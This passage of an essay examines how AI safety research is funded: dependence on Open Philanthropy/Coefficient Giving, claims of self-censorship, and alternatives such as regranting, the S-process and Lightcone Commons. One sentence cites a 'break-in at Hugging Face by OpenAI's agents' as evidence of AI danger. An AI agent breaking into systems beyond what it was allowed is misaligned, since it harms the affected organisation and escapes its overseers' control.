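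AI safety researchers who lose a grant may also be able to continue their work at an AI company. If Kochi was right, malaria scientists who depended on Gates had fewer such alternatives. For technical agendas with some commercial use, company budgets could provide some of the stability that New York City gave its small schools.

The nuclear case is the closer parallel for work that checks or criticises AI companies. Toma pointed out that the American government spends $63.4 billion a year on nuclear weapons and related work, far more than philanthropists can give, but that its interests can conflict with those of the rest of the world. She wanted private donors to pay for an independent check on governments. An AI company has a similar conflict of interest when someone proposes to audit its models or regulate its products, so researchers who work on audits or regulation would have few other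 sources of funding if their main funder left.

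## Objections to reliance on one funder and the arrangements tried in response

In 2024, Alexander Berger relayed the news that Good Ventures would leave some areas, and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk". Dustin Moskovitz, who provided the money, also wanted more funders. People in the field mostly agree that the dependence is a problem, but disagree about how it affects researchers' judgement and which remedies would help.

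### Pleasing the funder

A common complaint is that people who need a funder's money hide what they think. *Doing EA Better* (2023) makes this case at length. About ten members of the effective altruism movement wrote it, most of whom worked on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They described Open Philanthropy's role in much of this work as almost hegemonic. They argued that it would be rational for applicants to drop an idea if it implies that the field is doing something fundamentally wrong, because one funder might reject them as a bad fit and others would hear about it.

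The writers stayed anonymous because they feared for their careers and future grants, so readers can't check the experiences they describe. Much of their evidence is also indirect. They noticed that few harsh critics won grants and that grantmakers had similar backgrounds, but harsh critics may have applied less often. Their most specific example concerns a paper by Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised the field's approach to existential risk. According to the anonymous writers, senior researchers tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Nothing in their account suggests that a funder asked the researchers to do this.

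Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure spent years on projects meant to bring in more donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a programme called Lightspeed Grants. In the discussion of the Good Ventures decision, he complained under his own name that Open Philanthropy had repeatedly discouraged this work, mostly through remarks by its staff and people close to them. When he asked it to support Lightspeed, he waited six months and then learned that it would fund only LessWrong, without anyone having asked him what Lightspeed would cost.

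Another participant thought it natural for Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to these projects, to pay for them, and Habryka agreed that the refusal wasn't crazy. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded him. Relying on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz also accepted that his own decisions had a "chilling effect". He said he had not intended this and would try to reduce it.

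Habryka has since called Open Philanthropy's overall effect harmful, yet in 2026 Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million through Habryka's new funding platform. So the criticism did not cut Habryka off permanently. But he had already lost most of his Open Philanthropy funding when he made it, and a researcher who still needs a renewal might not take the same risk.

None of this testimony describes a researcher hiding a bad result about their own agenda, which would delay redirection most. In the first year of a two-year grant from Open Philanthropy, for example, MIRI announced that its research programme had failed. The testimony makes concealment of this kind plausible but doesn't show how common it is. An anonymous survey would help only partly, because a specific complaint often reveals the grant and therefore the person complaining.

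Some people also defer to a funder without fearing it. A participant in the Good Ventures discussion had met people who used Open Philanthropy's division of its budget as a guide to spending their own money or time. A survey about self-censorship would miss them because they weren't hiding anything.

More funders would not necessarily make applicants more candid. According to Lightcone Commons, Habryka's platform, applicants usually apply to dozens of funders and reframe the project for each one. With four funders, the lie-detector team might flatter each in a different way, but it could also risk annoying one because the others could still fund it.

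### When one team's view shapes the field

Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide to the 21 research areas linked to hundreds of papers and suggested about a hundred projects. Open Philanthropy called the guide opinionated and asked for comments on its priorities. The guide is probably very useful to newcomers to the field, but if it leaves out a good idea, hundreds of potential applicants may overlook that idea too.

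Later that year, Coefficient Giving asked other donors to enter the field, partly so they could correct its blind spots and make different bets. It gave its slowness to expand technical safety work as one example. It also argued that policy groups are more persuasive when their donors suit their audience, such as conservative backers for a conservative group or European backers for a European one. It thought the whole field had too little money, and estimated that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reducing climate risks in 2023 as to AI safety in 2024.

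Suppose one funder overlooks 30% of good projects. If a second funder overlooks the same share but judges independently, both will overlook only 9%. If the second instead copies the first's verdict on half of the projects, both will overlook 19.5%. Two independent funders will also support more bad projects between them than one would alone. If each mistakenly supports 10% of bad projects, 19% will get support from at least one funder.

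*Issues with centralised grantmaking* makes the first half of this argument, on the ground that a few grantmakers cannot be expected to recognise every project worth funding. The second half is a reason for caution, particularly about projects that could do harm.

It matters whose judgement new donors follow. Coefficient says it can usually recommend grants to them that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Part of this advantage exists because Good Ventures won't fund some good projects. But the estimate is Coefficient's own, and a donor who acts on it relies on the same staff. Such a donor can help fill gaps that Coefficient knows about but can't fill itself. The field needs donors with other advisers to fill the gaps Coefficient doesn't know about. Coefficient's essay named two alternatives, Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical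 Opportunities Fund, and welcomed both.

Habryka thought that any new donor with more than about $200 million to give should set up a separate institution, because Open Philanthropy's staff would still worry about Moskovitz's reputation when they advised someone else. Moskovitz hoped instead that Open Philanthropy would have several large donors and become more independent of him. He said he would even be happy to leave its board.

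A dominant funder can reduce the harm from its preferences by announcing them. In a discussion of right-of-centre policy work on *lukeprog's quick takes*, one commenter accepted that Good Ventures may decline to fund whatever conflicts with its values. But the commenter argued that people need to know which areas are excluded, because someone who cares about one of them might do more good by earning money to fund it than by working in it.

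### The charge that money manufactures agreement

Critics outside the field make the broader accusation that a few wealthy donors have manufactured the appearance of agreement that AI is dangerous. These critics include Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about technology and the media, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI.

The donors pay for much of the public discussion as well as the research. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement was funding coverage of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute. Advice on careers in grantmaking can also come from a grantee. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* includes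 interviews with Coefficient's staff and discloses that Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours.

These payments don't show that anyone changed their mind for money, because a funder can choose researchers who already agree with it. Suppose that 100 of 200 researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe. A funder that worries about catastrophe supports 80 of them and 10 of the others. Of the 90 researchers it supports, 89% agree with it, although nobody has changed their view or said anything dishonest. If journalists and officials talk mainly to funded researchers, they will hear far more agreement than exists among researchers as a whole.

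The critics could be right that funding exaggerates agreement and still be wrong about the danger from AI. To show that money changes conclusions, someone would have to compare what researchers believed before and after their grants, or check whether funded and unfunded teams get different results from the same experiment. Some evidence of danger doesn't depend on donors, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A sceptic might still want it investigated by a group that, unlike Redwood Research, doesn't rely on Coefficient's money.

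The selection in this example would also slow redirection away from overestimated dangers. If an experiment suggested that some danger was smaller than expected, the researchers most inclined to believe the result would be those without grants, who would have the least money to follow it up.

### What a dominant funder does well

The strongest argument for concentrating funding is that few people can judge the work. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there were only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Besides reading applications, they look for founders and help start organisations. If four equal funders divided Coefficient's 43 AI grantmakers, each would have about 11, and three of the four might have nobody who could assess an applicant's unusual mathematical idea.

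Peter Favaloro, who runs Coefficient's technical programme, also said that a lack of grantmakers had limited its technical grants. But he added that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. 80,000 Hours warns that much of the new money for AI safety could take years to spend because there are too few grantmakers. A new donor without staff may therefore have to rely on someone else's judgement.

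Having one funder also saves grantees time. Coefficient typically takes up 20 hours of an applicant's time, so a small team that had to apply to ten funders that each took as long would spend 200 hours, or five working weeks, raising one year's budget.

Several funders may also wait for one another. Manifund (2026) calls this "funder chicken", in which each funder hopes another will pay so that it can keep its own money for something else. For a new agenda, these weeks or months of waiting are part of the redirection delay. A single funder has no other funder to wait for, and Coefficient approved Resolution's $160 million within six weeks.

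The last advantage of a single funder is that it can end an agenda. Suppose a finding discredits an agenda, and each funder has a 30% chance of continuing to support it anyway. The agenda then has a 30% chance of surviving if it has one funder, and a 76% chance if it has four who decide independently. With four, it would usually survive at a smaller size, which might be what the field needs if the finding is mistaken.

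These advantages are greatest when a field is small and few people can evaluate it. *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* similarly argues that more centralisation was good for effective altruism around 2015, but that the right amount changes with circumstances. AI safety now has far more money than it did then, but still few grantmakers.

### Why grantees want long, flexible grants

For people who live on grants, the length of a grant matters mainly because it affects whether they can plan their lives. *Doing EA Better* was written by a group of people, most of whom had precarious, grant-funded jobs or were living on savings while they applied for money. Lightcone waited six months for an answer, which would have used up half of a one-year grant. If the lie-detector team has a one-year grant and must apply again six months before it ends, it will have only six months of results to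 show.

Some funders already offer flexible general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave nearly all of its 2025 grants as general support, though often for one named project within a larger organisation. A university, for example, could not spend such a grant on another laboratory.

Security matters most to a grantee who might otherwise leave the field, and it doesn't have to cost much. In October 2023, a regrantor at Manifund, which gives individuals budgets to grant on their own judgement, paid the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 to study AI consciousness for five weeks instead of applying for jobs. A year later he founded Eleos AI, a research organisation that has raised more than $2 million. This success doesn't show that short grants are generally enough, because nobody hears about the people who ran out of money after five weeks.

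### Share limits, matching and conditional money

Many of Coefficient's leading grantees aim to get no more than half of their income from any one source. Each dollar such a grantee raises from other donors lets it accept another dollar from Coefficient. With a 40% limit it could accept 67 cents, and with a 75% limit, three dollars. Coefficient describes this to new donors as an implicit match, and has occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches too.

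The same rule magnifies cuts. Suppose a team has $500,000 from Coefficient and $500,000 from others. If the others withdraw $300,000, the team can accept only $200,000 from Coefficient, and its budget falls from $1 million to $400,000. Outside donors who noticed a decisive finding could therefore force a large change even if Coefficient had not accepted the finding, but they could also cause the same cut by losing interest for an unrelated reason.

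A share limit doesn't shorten any grant, and it adds independent judgement only if the other donors assess the work themselves. If Coefficient advises those donors, the team has more funders, but the same people have judged its work. Not every grantee can adopt the limit, because while Coefficient supplies 54% of the field's money, some must depend on it for more than half of their budgets.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges to encourage other donors and make grantees less dependent on it. It pays these pledges only as grantees raise money elsewhere, and its system favoured applicants who accepted one. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million it recommended. Some matches bring in no extra outside money, however, because the donor would have given anyway.

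A matching pledge is a kind of conditional tranche, but it depends on other donors' confidence rather than the result of the research. Conditions on hiring, like those in Resolution's grant, don't test the research either. For the lie detector, a funder could make the second year's money depend on whether the method works on a model the team has never seen. Compared with guaranteeing three years of funding, enforcing such a test every year would cut the average wait for money to leave a failed agenda from 1.5 years to six months. The team would lose much of the security of a three-year grant, but the funder could restore some of it by letting the team keep the money for different work if it reported the failure itself.

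### Regranting and a 53-fold return

In 2025, 13 regrantors at Manifund gave away $2 million. Manifund (2026) plans to start most regrantors with about $100,000 and give more to those who find promising projects. It argues that the first $100,000 from someone with specialised knowledge will often do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, where they may hear of a result before any foundation does.

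Manifund's favourite example is the $143,000 its regrantors gave to Timaeus, which is now part of Resolution. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million. That is 53 times the $599,700 that Timaeus raised from all its donors in 2023. At that multiple, Manifund's $143,000 stake would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that the whole regranting programme had spent.

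The calculation treats all the donations in a year as one investment round, and assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its imaginary stock every year. It also depends heavily on the assumption that Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit. If Timaeus deserves 10%, the return is 27-fold and the stake is worth $3.8 million. This one grant paid for the entire programme only if Timaeus deserves at least 14%.

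A bigger problem is that fundraising measures what other people are willing to spend. If Resolution used its $160 million and discovered nothing, the return would still be 53-fold. A start-up's investors can also be wrong, but the company eventually has to sell something. Austin Chen of Manifund similarly observes in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that many businesses get more feedback from reality than research nonprofits do.

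Most of the later money in this example came from Coefficient, so the calculation mainly rewards regrantors for predicting Coefficient's decisions. Manifund advises donors to consider which regrantors have had the best returns when choosing where to give. If all donors did this, budgets would shift toward regrantors who agreed with Coefficient, even if those who disagreed were right. It would be better to ask independent researchers, some years later, which results they had used and which ideas had survived testing.

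Some of Manifund's other choices look more independent. It supported Long's work on AI consciousness eight months before Good Ventures declined to fund research on digital minds, and Eleos later raised money from Macroscopic and Longview. By contrast, its regrantors gave $335,000 to Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, after Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already provided $2 million. Manifund also made a successful $25,000 grant to Joseph Bloom for six months of work, which included a widely used set of tools for sparse autoencoders. The tools may have been valuable partly because they helped others find the method's weaknesses, but their popularity alone doesn't show that.

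Regranting shortens commitments, since many of the grants cover only a few weeks or months. It can also add independent judgement, but the amounts are still tiny. In 2025, Manifund's regrantors gave about 0.5% of what Coefficient gave.

### Twelve judges and one donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has people other than the donor assess applications. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn was the only donor in its main round, and there were twelve of these recommenders. Under the fund's method, the S-process, each recommender estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. A recommender might value an organisation's first $100,000 highly and its next $100,000 much less. Tallinn then enters similar estimates for the recommenders, to show how much money he wants each of them to direct. A program calculates grants from these estimates, the recommenders discuss the grants and revise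 their estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Six recommenders sat on the main panel. Two other panels had three recommenders each and paid special attention to freedom and fairness. The fund also created an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's estimates. The table shows how much each contributed to four of the grants, in thousands of dollars.

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average | Total |
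|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | 754 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 754 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| GovAI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| FAR.AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |

PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligence in natural and artificial systems, would have received very little if the main panel had decided alone. Most of FAR.AI's grant came from the average, perhaps because many recommenders liked it without making it a top priority. The differences don't measure disagreement exactly, since a panel may give less when it expects another to fund the same organisation, and recommenders may have had conflicts of interest. Still, one donor's money reached organisations that a single panel might have rejected.

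The S-process therefore involves more people in judging grants but doesn't add donors. It doesn't set the length of a grant, but in each round Tallinn can choose new recommenders or change how much he trusts them. He can also ignore them all, and if he stopped giving, their independence wouldn't help grantees.

*EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an excerpt from *Doing EA Better*, goes further and suggests distributing some money by lottery among proposals that pass a first screening, then comparing the results with those of ordinary grantmaking. The writers marked this as one of their less certain ideas. Avin's simulations give it some support, and a lottery would at least fund a few people whom no panel had chosen.

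### Donors who commit nothing in advance

In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a version of this system that is open to many donors. Rounds take place every three months. Donors can see the applications and almost all the evaluations before they promise anything, and can leave at any time until the round ends. Once they confirm their final amounts, they have two months to pay, and the platform permanently bars anyone who does not.

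Each donor ranks projects, evaluators or both. Donors who want the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one has $9 million and another $3 million, and both want to give a team its first $100,000. The first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. If only the second wants the team to have another $50,000, it pays that alone. No donor can veto another's grant. Splitting the cost gives donors less reason to wait for someone else to pay, although a donor can still understate how much it likes a project.

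The platform has completed its first round, in which it expected to distribute $15–25 million. On Habryka's tentative list of funders, Tallinn and Moskovitz would supply about 60% of the money. Caleb Parikh led two other funds on the list and was also an evaluator. As with the S-process, the platform's independence comes more from its evaluators than from its donors. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to how well AI companies do.

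Evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct through them, so one who attracts $2 million earns $40,000. This pays for careful work, but it gives evaluators, like applicants, a reason to please donors. Evaluators can also see one another's rankings by default, which helps them catch mistakes but makes it easier to copy a respected colleague. The platform could keep the debate and preserve more independence by hiding the rankings until everyone has submitted a first version.

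Lightcone Commons shortens donors' commitments more than any of the other arrangements. If an evaluator learned in March that lie detection had failed, donors could direct new money elsewhere by June. Habryka hopes to switch to monthly rounds, with decisions in two to three weeks. Grants already made would continue, and a donor could still pay for several years at once.

This flexibility makes funding less predictable for grantees. If a donor has a 90% chance of returning for each quarterly round, it has a 66% chance of taking part in all of the next four rounds and a 28% chance of taking part in all of the next twelve. An organisation that wants to hire someone for three years would need a reserve or another source of money. The platform also lets donors give individuals a budget to make immediate grants, which are repaid from the next round if the evaluators agree. This helps projects start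 sooner but doesn't help them last longer.

Moskovitz once proposed that Good Ventures give a large endowment to an independent grantmaker and have no further say in how it spent the money. His team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. Critics had already blamed him for supporting a San Francisco district attorney because a group he had funded for other work later backed the man. Habryka had long favoured an endowment but by 2024 thought it was too late, while Moskovitz said he might return to the idea if nothing else produced real diversity. An endowment would create a funder that could disagree with Good Ventures without fear of losing its budget. But it would also be a very long commitment, and Good Ventures could not take the money back if the new grantmaker became attached to a failing agenda.
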